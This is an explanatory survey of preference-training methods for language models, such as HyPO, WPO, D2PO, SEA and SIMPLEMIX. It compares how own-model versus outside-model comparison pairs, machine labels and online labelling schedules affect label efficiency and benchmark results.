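Noise could matter especially for QPA because it asks about clips from the last few attempts, which tend to be alike. If two 50-step clips earn 0.60 and 0.61 per step, their totals differ by 0.5, and a Bradley-Terry rater picks the better one only 62% of the time. If the second clip earned 0.70 per step, the rater would pick it over 99% of the time. QPA's main experiments use a rater that always picks the better clip, so they may overstate how well QPA would work with a noisy one.

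Hu and colleagues ran one small check with human raters, in which two of the researchers gave 100 labels on Cheetah-run. QPA still learned faster than PEBBLE. But the raters could skip pairs they found too hard to judge, and skipped pairs did not count towards the 100.

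## Can a language model's fresh responses help without new human labels?

Fresh responses can help without new labels in two ways. A developer can use them to measure how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and can compare them using a reward model fitted to the existing labels. Both uses get more out of the existing labels without adding information about what people want, but they require generating text. An alternative that needs less compute generates no new responses and gives more weight to stored pairs that the current policy might have written.

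Below, a "real" label comes from a human or simulated rater. A "machine" label comes from the learner's own reward model and doesn't count against the label budget.

### Measuring drift with unlabelled responses

DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the stored pairs, so the probabilities of other responses can change without affecting it. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Raters preferred A to B, but nobody has judged C.

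| Response | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.495 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Both policies make A twice as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss, even though Policy 2 nearly always writes C. The KL divergence from the reference model distinguishes them, since it is 0.06 for Policy 1 and 3.9 for Policy 2.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, therefore added this divergence to the loss. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), minimises

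$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\rho(y)\big],$$

where $\rho(y)$ is again the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, and the developer chooses the strength $\lambda$. They arrived at it through a theorem about coverage, which a later section explains.

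The KL term needs samples from the current policy because it averages over what that policy writes. Policy 2 writes C 91% of the time, and each C has a log ratio of $\log(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$. For the stored responses A and B, the log ratios are −2.1 and −2.8. Averaging those would give a negative number, which no KL divergence can be. The stored responses show that A and B have become rarer, but not where the probability has gone. (A few other papers from 2024 penalise the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's responses and so needs no new text.)

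Estimating the gradient takes some care, since changing the policy changes both the log ratios and how often each response appears. Differentiating the KL term gives two parts. One is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\rho(y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

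In code, HyPO multiplies the log probability of each sampled response by its log ratio, which it treats as a constant. Differentiating the sampled log ratios directly would give a gradient that averages to zero, so it would contribute only noise. In the example, each time Policy 2 writes C, the update lowers C's probability with a strength of 4.5. The update is an ordinary policy gradient in which a response's reward falls as the policy favours it more relative to the reference model.

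Each HyPO update uses a batch of stored preference pairs to compute the DPO loss and a batch of prompts for which the current policy generates new responses. Nobody judges the new responses, and HyPO trains no reward model or value function.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with three runs each and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference model |
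|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 |

KL divergence falls substantially, as expected, because HyPO penalises it directly. The higher win rates are more informative, and the larger model's improvement is well outside the spread between runs. HyPO also drifted less than DPO when training continued for five passes over the data. Its win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work.

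The results for chatbots were weaker. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of labelled pairs. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to 805 instructions against GPT-4 Turbo's. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the win rate was 26.0% for the starting model, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 harder questions, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

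HyPO uses the same labels as DPO and adds a batch of generated responses at every update. The experiments don't show how many more labels DPO would have needed to match HyPO's results, so the saving in labels is unknown. Li and Khashabi later used HyPO as a baseline for SIMPLEMIX, which the next section covers. Hybrid-DPO, from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), is also abbreviated HyPO but is unrelated. It changes only how DPO treats pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly.

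### Giving more weight to familiar pairs

In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to get some of the benefit of fresh responses without generating any. Suppose the current policy generated pairs of responses endlessly, and the developer kept only those that matched a labelled pair in the dataset. Each labelled pair would then turn up in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Weighted Preference Optimization instead multiplies each labelled pair's DPO loss by that product, again treating it as a constant.

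For real text, multiplying the probabilities of many tokens produces extreme values, as it does with importance weights. WPO therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token in a response has a probability of 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.5 whatever the response's length.

A further correction deals with uncertainty. Where ten next words are equally plausible, even a word that the policy chose itself has a probability of only 0.1. WPO divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point:

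$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_v p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response and $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the policy gives token $v$ at position $t$.

With ten equally likely words, the denominator is $10\times0.1^2 = 0.1$, so each word's ratio is 1. If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the denominator is 0.38 and their ratios are 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. So the policy's own text gets a weight near 1 whether or not the topic is predictable.

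Zhou and colleagues trained on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, with five runs per method. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with WPO for a Mistral 7B model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both gains are several times larger than the variation between runs. The Mistral model reached only 22.0% when WPO was used without its correction for uncertainty. Average MT-Bench scores barely changed, but a judge comparing responses to the same questions preferred WPO's to DPO's about 60% of the time.

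Weighting pairs only by their rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the preferred response was usually worse than plain DPO. This may be because lowering the probability of a bad response achieves little if the policy would never have written it.

#### How this differs from importance weighting

WPO's weight looks like an importance weight without its denominator. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the exact weight divides by the probability that the original policy would write the pair. Suppose the original policy wrote one kind of pair four times as often as another, and the current policy writes both equally often. A dataset of 100 such pairs contains about 80 of the common kind and 20 of the rare kind. Exact weights of 0.625 and 2.5 give each kind a total weight of 50. WPO weights every pair equally, so the ratio stays at 80 to 20. Its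 weights are correct only if the original policy was equally likely to write every response.

Leaving out the denominator also makes WPO practical, because the method can be used without knowing which model wrote the text or how probable the text was under that model. WPO therefore works on public datasets with text from many sources, which Ackermann and colleagues' correction can't use. Neither method applies exact weights to language models, since averaging over tokens makes WPO's weights more uniform, and Ackermann and colleagues' weights are more uniform still.

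In 2025 Ackermann and colleagues tested WPO against DPO on pairs of responses from the starting model. On summaries, WPO changed the win rate by +3.3, +1.0, −0.3 and +1.2 points for four models. On the chatbot task, it lowered the win rate for both models, by 1.5 and 3.1 points. Only the +3.3 figure averages several runs. WPO did worse than DPO in half of these comparisons, although Ackermann and colleagues describe it as a consistent improvement. The stored text may have needed less correction than in the original WPO tests, because it came from the starting model rather than from other models.

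WPO needs no new labels or generated text, so it takes fewer resources than the other methods discussed here, but this also limits it. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO keeps DPO's relative objective, so training can still widen the gap between two responses by making both less likely. Reweighting responses A and B also cannot reveal that the policy has moved to a third response, C. Zhou and colleagues themselves acknowledge that WPO still falls short of training on the policy's own responses.

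### Letting a reward model label fresh pairs

A reward model can judge responses like C, though not always correctly. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps when no new real labels arrive. They used 50,000 real labels on the starting model's responses in three ways: DPO on the stored pairs, PPO with a fixed reward model, and DPO on fresh pairs labelled by that reward model. Each of four artificial tasks used a formula as the rater. One formula counted different nouns, one counted how many of 30 chosen words appeared, one rewarded text to which a larger model assigns a higher probability than a smaller one does, and one penalised errors in worked arithmetic. Higher scores are better.

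| Training method | Nouns | Chosen words | Larger-model text | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on fresh pairs with machine labels | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Fresh pairs with machine labels did best on every task, although all methods used the same real labels. The benefit ranged from nearly tripling DPO's score on nouns to adding about one word on the chosen-words task.

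#### One training round

D2PO adds a few new real labels to keep the reward model accurate. It first trains both the policy and the reward model on 1,600 real labels of existing text. On the chosen-words task, it used 4,000 new real labels and 64,000 machine labels, or 16 for each new real one. At that ratio, a round with 100 new real labels runs as follows.

1. The policy writes two responses to each of 1,600 prompts.
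2. The reward model picks the better response in each pair, and the policy takes DPO steps on these 1,600 machine labels.
3. The system selects 100 of the pairs, usually those in which the reward model gives the two responses the closest scores, and the rater labels them.
4. The reward model trains on the 100 real labels, and so does the policy.

Selecting pairs at random in step 3 generally worked about as well.

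*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) relies less on machine labels and more on choosing which pairs of responses to show the rater. Its method, SEA, trains an ensemble of 20 small reward models that share one frozen language model as their base. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses. SEA takes the response that a randomly chosen ensemble member scores highest, then picks a second response so that the members disagree as much as possible about which of the two is better. After the first 1,000 samples, 70% of the pairs go to the rater and a random ensemble member labels the rest. The policy trains on both. Liu and colleagues compare this to Dyna, a 1990 reinforcement learning design in which a learner practises on its own model of the world between real experiences.

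| Per round | D2PO, chosen words | SEA |
|---|---|---|
| Responses written | 3,200 | 2,560 |
| New real labels | 100 | about 90 |
| Machine labels | 1,600 | about 38 |
| Responses per real label | 32 | about 29 |

Both methods generate roughly 30 responses per real label, whereas simply labelling fresh pairs would take two. Asghari and colleagues' 2026 method generates 32.

#### How many labels this saves

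On the chosen-words task, D2PO needed 100 new real labels to reach a score that took 300 when training on fresh real labels alone. That score, about 35, is above the maximum of 30 that the task's description allows, so the exact level is unclear. Both methods also received 1,600 labels at the start, which brings the totals to 1,700 and 1,900, a saving of about a tenth. If D2PO's machine labels were spread evenly over training, it generated about 3,200 responses by the time it reached that score, compared with about 600 for the alternative. That is 13 extra responses for each label saved, which is worthwhile when a person supplies the labels.

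On the other tasks, D2PO reached the top score on nouns sooner and scored higher on the larger-model task, but had no clear advantage in arithmetic. These models were small, with 1.3 billion parameters for arithmetic and 125 million for the other three tasks. Singhal and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on UltraFeedback prompts. With 500 new labels from GPT-4, which cost $60 per run, D2PO improved the models more than training on real labels alone, as measured by the same kind of GPT-4 scores. They found no consistent pattern on AlpacaEval 2.

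SEA's reported savings are larger. On summaries of Reddit posts, it needed only a fifth to a half as many real labels as ordinary online DPO to reach the same win rates. These labels came from a large reward model, and each experiment had three runs. SEA also did best when GPT-4o mini supplied the labels instead, though the results were noisier.

Machine labels probably account for only a small part of this saving. Even if a machine label were as good as a real one, replacing 30% of the real labels would reduce the number needed by a factor of only $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$. The rest most likely comes from choosing pairs carefully. The two parts interact, because training on machine labels steers the policy towards responses that the ensemble rates highly, which provides better candidates for the pairs. In an ablation with a 1-billion-parameter model, actively choosing pairs improved on ordinary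 online DPO, and adding machine labels improved results further.

### How labelling errors spread

Machine labels outnumber real ones by 16 to 1 in the D2PO round above, so the reward model's mistakes can easily outweigh the rater's judgements. If the reward model is right about 80% of the pairs, 320 of its 1,600 labels are wrong. If these errors are random, they largely cancel out, and the surplus of 960 correct labels over wrong ones is still a much stronger signal than 100 real labels. At 55% accuracy the surplus falls to 160, and at 50% the machine labels are only noise.

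Systematic errors are worse because they don't cancel out. They lead to the overoptimisation described earlier, in which the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates and the reward model becomes less accurate.

Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to 50,000 labels, kept it fixed, and checked its judgements on pairs from the changing policy. On most tasks its accuracy fell as training went on, and on the chosen-words and arithmetic tasks it was at times about 50%, no better than guessing. The reward model that D2PO updated with regular real labels stayed better than chance and sometimes improved, even though it was trained on far fewer labels in total. On UltraFeedback prompts, where an existing reward model supplied the labels, the updated model was also more accurate than a fixed one early in training, but by a smaller margin.

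Both D2PO and SEA train their reward models only on real labels, so an error in a machine label can mislead the policy but can't directly train the reward model to repeat it. Singhal and colleagues also tried letting the policy label its own pairs, using the score implied by its probabilities as in DPO. The policy then trained on its own mistakes, and the updated policy labelled the next batch. Training failed to converge on the nouns and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on the chosen-words task, although self-labelling was the best option on the larger-model task. A separate model trained with DPO on real labels alone worked about as well as an ordinary reward model, so keeping the labeller separate from the policy seems to matter more than which kind of model it is.

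Ackermann and colleagues' 2025 experiments gave similar results. They tested RLP-SPG, a 2024 method that retrains the reward model on machine-labelled responses from the current policy. It had a lower win rate than PPO in three of four comparisons. On summaries, it scored 57.1% against PPO's 62.9% in one comparison and 72.8% against 80.5% in the other. On the two chatbot tests, it scored 60.8% against 66.1% and 23.6% against 21.3%. The evidence is limited because Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own version of the method, and the 57.1% win rate varied by almost 10 points between runs. On summaries, RLP-SPG also trained on only 200,000 responses, compared with 300,000 for PPO.

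## How much of a language model's comparison data should be its own?

Half is a reasonable default if the available text from other models is good, but no single share suits every model. A model's own responses tend to work better for maths and code, and for models that have already had extensive training. Responses from other sources help most when the model is still weak. When the two are combined, always marking the other source's response as the better one can erase nearly all the benefit.

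Below, "own" responses come from the starting model, or from the latest model in studies with several rounds. The first round of own responses is therefore on-policy only in the looser sense. "Outside" responses come from other models or from people. The experiments use DPO unless stated otherwise, and AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates corrected for length.

### Equal shares of own and outside pairs

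Li and Khashabi varied only the source of the labelled pairs. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters: a version of Tulu 3 that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which had already been through preference training. The outside pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by models ranging from small ones to GPT-4, or from HelpSteer2, another public dataset. To produce the model's own pairs, the starting model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Their method, SIMPLEMIX, draws on both sources with equal probability. Every method trained on the same number of pairs, but generating the model's own responses took extra computing.

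| Training pairs | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Outside | 14.2% | 14.7% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Own | 15.2% | 15.3% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| Half of each | 20.6% | 21.1% | 29.4% | 29.1% |

The two pure sources score within a point of each other in every column, and the mixture beats both. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points, but that figure matches only the two Tulu columns. The average gain is 3.0 points for Llama and 4.5 across all four columns. Their reported lead of 3.05 points over more complex methods, including HyPO from the previous section, also matches only the Tulu results, and the lead for Llama is 1.8 points. On eight other tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, the mixture improved the average score by at most 1.4 points.

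One reason to mix the two sources is that they help with different tasks. When Li and Khashabi split Llama's AlpacaEval 2 results by type of request, the model's own pairs did better than outside pairs by 5.7 points on maths and 7.0 on coding, but worse by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Open-ended requests have many good answers, and several different models may supply more of them than one can. Response length did not explain the split. However, each category has only a fraction of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, so the 3-point differences are weak evidence.

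If variety is what matters, a model might be able to supply it by itself. Li and Khashabi asked Llama for deliberately different answers, which gave a win rate of 21.4%, and sampled its words more randomly, which gave 26.2% to 26.9%. Both fell short of the mixture's 29.4%. But the reward model gave these responses average scores of −9.4 or below, compared with −3.4 for the mixture, so the mixture may have won because its responses were better rather than more varied.

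With the total number of pairs fixed, equal shares of the model's own pairs and outside pairs beat the other ratios for both models. Li and Khashabi also trained Llama on 10% to 50% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, selected by the total reward of the two responses (a measure of their quality), by how probable the responses were under the starting model, by the gap in reward, or by how different the responses were. Selecting by total reward worked best at every size except 50%. Mixing the top 40% with an equal number of the model's own pairs improved on the unfiltered mixture.

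### Which response wins matters too

SIMPLEMIX combines two sets of pairs, whereas *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the sources within each pair. *AIR* also started from Tulu 3 and collected eight responses to each prompt, four from the model itself and four from a pool of open models. Llama 3.1 70B scored each response from 0 to 9. Each training run used 30,000 pairs, with the same distribution of score gaps whatever the source.

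Pairing one of the model's own responses with each of the four outside responses worked best. Averaged across benchmarks, it scored 1.4 points higher than pairs made only of outside responses and 2.6 points higher than pairs made only of the model's own. The order stayed the same when a different language model scored the responses. Mixing the sources helped less when the data were already good. When He and colleagues selected pairs with high scores as well as moderate score gaps, the average rose from 42.6 to 44.0, and mixing the sources then raised it only to 44.6.

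In these mixed pairs, either response could win. He and colleagues also tried pairs in which the same source always won. The table gives the average over three benchmarks.

| Pairs of one own and one outside response | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 16.9 |
| Either response can win | 29.4 |
| Own response always wins | 23.4 |
| Outside response always wins | 15.9 |

When the outside response always won, the model ended up slightly worse than it had started. He and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut. For example, if outside responses always win and usually begin with a heading, while the model's own responses never do, the model can satisfy almost every label by preferring headings, without learning anything about answer quality. If each source wins some of the time, the heading no longer predicts the label. When the model's own responses always lose, every DPO update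 also discourages its own way of writing.

The experiment may overstate the problem, because the one-sided sets paired high-scoring winners with low-scoring losers, and these large score gaps could have caused part of the damage. In another test, He and colleagues found that large gaps gave results 5.4 points worse than moderate ones.

### When outside pairs do harm

Always preferring the outside response is a natural choice in maths, where a textbook solution can be paired with a model's wrong answer. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested this and the three other combinations on Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters. The outside winners were the reference solutions in a maths dataset, and the outside losers came from a weaker Qwen model. For the own pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight responses, using the reference solution as a guide. The table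 shows how often the trained models gave a correct answer with correct working, as judged by GPT-4.

| Winner | Loser | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Both models improved most with pairs of their own responses, and pairing textbook solutions with the model's own errors barely helped. But only the smaller model did much worse with outside text. The larger one gained 2.1 points from entirely outside pairs, compared with 3.0 from its own. The smaller model's "own" responses came from the larger one, because it could not write enough good solutions itself. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models write very similar text because they had the same training data, but the smaller model may have benefited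 from the larger model's better solutions as well as from familiar text. GPT-4's careful selection also gave the own pairs an advantage.

Yan and colleagues explain the harm through the gradients of the DPO loss. If the policy gives the winner probability $\pi^+$ and the loser probability $\pi^-$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^-} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

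When the winner and the loser both have probability 0.12, the loss is equally sensitive to each probability. If the loser's falls to 0.002 while the winner's stays at 0.12, the loss becomes 60 times as sensitive to the loser's, and training mainly suppresses the loser. The two responses answer the same prompt and share many words, so the winner can become less likely too, and the probability moves to responses that appear in no pair, like response C in the previous section. Responses from outside the model are improbable from the start, so training on them reaches this point sooner. In the maths experiments, the losers' probability fell most slowly when the pairs came from the model itself, which fits this explanation.

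The formula is less decisive than it looks, because the imbalance depends on the units. The derivatives with respect to the *logarithms* of the two probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in sign:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi^-} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi^+}.$$

Gradients for individual tokens are also similar in scale, according to an appendix to the paper. Much of the explanation must therefore be how an update to one response affects others, which the formula does not describe.

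Text from another model also helped little in *CroCo*. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from pairs written by aya-3B, and often gained nothing, whereas training on its own pairs did better in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the text rather than its quality, and text from aya-3B worked well for aya-3B itself. Still, a model with 9 billion parameters may learn little from one with 3 billion.

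### A stronger model's text

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested training smaller models on comparison pairs written by a much stronger one, Qwen2.5 72B. For each prompt, a reward model scored five responses from Qwen and five from the smaller model, and the best and worst from each source became a pair. A version of Mistral 7B with little training beyond supervised fine-tuning scored clearly higher on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on Qwen's pairs than on its own. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already been trained more extensively, did better with their own pairs, even though the reward model still rated Qwen's responses higher on average.

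Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between quality and familiarity, and they designed their method to get both. The stronger model writes only the first few tokens of a response, usually two to eight, and the model in training writes the rest. In one example, when asked for a specific event, Gemma refuses on its own but describes one in detail if the stronger model supplies the opening "A few years ago". A good opening tends to lead to a good response. Among Llama's responses, the reward for the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the reward for the whole response.

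The table shows how this worked with Qwen's text. Familiarity is the weight that Zhou and colleagues use in WPO. It is near 1 for text the model might have written itself.

| Responses | Average reward (Gemma) | Familiarity (Gemma) | AlpacaEval 2, Gemma | AlpacaEval 2, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 46.9% |
| Own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Own, after an outside opening | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 50.6% |

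A few outside tokens gave Gemma most of the improvement in reward and hardly changed how familiar the text was. The method also helped when the outside model was a poor match. Gemma scored only 57.2% with pairs written entirely by Athene-70B, but 70.1% when Athene wrote only the openings. Some of the method's advantage over pairs written entirely by Gemma may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their method but used previously recommended settings for Gemma's own pairs.

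These results help explain why the studies disagree. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a preference pair's usefulness depends on the model and how it is trained as well as on the data, and criticises earlier work for considering only the data. Qwen's text was good for a barely trained Mistral but second-best for Gemma.

### Does the best source change during training?

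If a weak model needs outside text and a stronger one does not, the best source should change as a model improves. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* by training three models for two rounds with every order of own and outside pairs. The outside responses came from UltraFeedback, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores.

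| Pairs used | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Outside | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Outside, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then outside | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama always gained more from its own pairs. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, always did better with outside pairs, though it barely improved with either. Zephyr, here another lightly trained Mistral 7B, at first gained much more from outside pairs, as in Wang and colleagues' test. After a round of outside pairs, it gained 12.5 points from its own and only 3.0 from more outside ones. Zephyr reached 33.3% when trained on outside pairs and then its own, but only 22.2% in the reverse order.

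Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely produces good responses, so it needs varied examples to learn what raters like. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can already find good responses and needs high-quality examples to refine its choices.

To separate the effects of quality and variety from the effect of who wrote the text, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3. Llama 3's text was better and less varied than UltraFeedback's, and neither came from Zephyr. In the first round, the Llama pairs added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's added 12.7. In the second round, after training on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points and more UltraFeedback pairs added 3.0. This reversal supports the idea of two stages. But Zephyr's own pairs added 12.5 points in the second round, so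 the source of the text may matter as well as its quality and variety.

#### Finding the stage

A developer needs to know the stage before choosing the data. Sun and colleagues propose a simple check:

1. For each prompt, take two own and two outside responses.
2. Compare each own response with each outside response, which makes four comparisons.
3. Count the wins over all prompts. If outside responses win more often, train on outside pairs. Otherwise, train on own pairs.

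The result is a score between 0 and 1, where a score above 0.5 favours the model's own pairs. (The paper's printed formula gives the share of wins for outside responses, but the algorithm and the results fit only if the score is the share for own responses.) Before training, Llama scored 0.62 and Phi-2 scored 0.23. Zephyr scored 0.40 at first and 0.66 after a round of outside pairs, so the check correctly indicated a switch to own pairs.

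Including two more models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, the check picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. In eight of the 15, the two sources' results differed by less than two points. The exception was Zephyr after a round of its own pairs, when its score of 0.58 favoured own pairs but they added only 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for outside pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the own responses, which had a length-corrected win rate of 46% against the outside ones. Following the check also did serious harm once with SLiC-HF, another way of training on pairs. Llama's score of 0.66 after a round of outside pairs favoured own pairs, but a round of those cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

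The results for *InCo-DPO* are also a problem for the check. Qwen's responses had higher average rewards than Gemma's or Llama's own, so they would probably have won most comparisons. The check would then have recommended outside pairs, but the models' own pairs worked better. A judge's view of quality is evidently not enough to choose the source when the outside text is very unfamiliar to the model.

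Where the check works, it could require few enough comparisons for human raters to do it. Distinguishing a score of 0.62 from 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 70 independent comparisons. It would take over 1,000 for a score of 0.47, which Qwen2.5 1.5B had after a round of outside pairs. The check also selects only one source at a time. Sun and colleagues suggest gradual blending as future work. Neither they nor Li and Khashabi compared a switch between sources with a constant half-and-half mixture.

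### The model's own earlier text

A model trained over several rounds also has a third source, the responses it wrote in earlier rounds. Meta's experience with *Llama 2* (2023) shows why these can be worth keeping. Meta trained successive versions of its chat model by sampling many responses, selecting the best with a reward model, and fine-tuning on them. At first, each version learned only from the responses of the version before. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training data and reported, without giving figures, that this solved the problem.

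This was fine-tuning on single responses rather than DPO on pairs, so it doesn't show that old comparisons would have the same effect. But it does show that training on a narrow set of recent text can make a model lose skills without the loss showing in its average score. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually with the best model from the previous round but sometimes with the version that was best at a particular skill.

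### Labels from reward models

In all five main comparisons of own and outside text, reward models or general language models labelled the pairs instead of people, and language models also judged most of the results. The choice of labeller can affect results as much as the source of the text. In He and colleagues' experiments, the average score rose by 1.4 points when Llama 3.1 70B replaced the reward model that Li and Khashabi had used. Mixing sources instead of using only outside responses gave the same gain.

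When labelling is automatic, counting each pair as one label also understates the work that own data would require from human raters. Most of these studies build each own pair by picking the best and worst of several responses. A person comparing two responses at a time could need 6 judgements to do this for five responses and 10 for eight, even with the most efficient procedure. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a Russian-language model trained only on its own pairs, used a reward model to choose from 16 responses per prompt. By hand, that could take 22 judgements for each of its 100,000 pairs.

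Public datasets such as HelpSteer2, by contrast, come with labels, so a developer can use them without spending the label budget. Studies that use equal numbers of outside and own pairs don't account for this advantage. A developer with 60,000 labelled outside pairs and enough money for 1,000 human judgements could reach equal shares only by discarding nearly all the outside pairs or by repeating the model's own pairs many times. None of these studies tested which would work better, or whether the 1,000 new labels would help more in a separate round at the end.

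## How many labels does it save to collect them during training?

In a simulation at Google DeepMind, collecting labels during training and choosing which pairs to label reduced the number of labels needed more than tenfold. Studies with human raters have found that labels on a newer policy's responses can be more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's responses, but they did not measure how many labels this saves.

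### Four schedules

An earlier section used the DeepMind experiment, by Asghari and colleagues, to show how extra text can replace labels. They started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and maths. They collected labels in batches of 64, one per prompt, and used four schedules to determine which responses the rater compared.

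| Schedule | Source of the labelled responses | Reward model training | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, before the policy trains | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | From scratch each round, on all labels so far | Random |
| Online | Current policy | A small update after every batch | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current policy | A small update after every batch | The two of 16 that cause most disagreement |

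In all four schedules, the policy trains on responses it has just generated, so this can't explain the differences between them. "Offline" here means only that the labels are for the starting model's responses.

The offline and periodic schedules differ only in when they collect labels. The other two also train the policy differently. They rank 16 responses with the reward model and train on the highest and lowest, which gives eight ordered pairs per label instead of two. They also add a small constant to the update, explained below. The offline schedule had an advantage too, because Asghari and colleagues saved its policy every 160 updates and kept the version that did best with the simulated rater on 1,000 test prompts. Its label count doesn't include the rater's judgments on those prompts.

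The schedules also treat old labels differently. The periodic schedule keeps every label and refits the reward model to all of them each round, and it restarts the policy from the starting model. After seven rounds it has processed four times as many batches as a single pass would. The two continuous schedules take one step on each new batch of labels and don't reuse it, so old labels remain only through their effect on the reward model's parameters. Asghari and colleagues don't test whether replaying old labels would save more labels.

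### The policy update

For a response $y$ and an alternative $y'$ to the same prompt, the continuous schedules change the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\Big(p(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{\ell}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)_\ell.$$

Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the rater would prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the sum runs over the tokens of $y$. The penalty keeps the policy near $\bar\pi$, a moving average of its recent versions. Because this average follows the policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it eventually moves.

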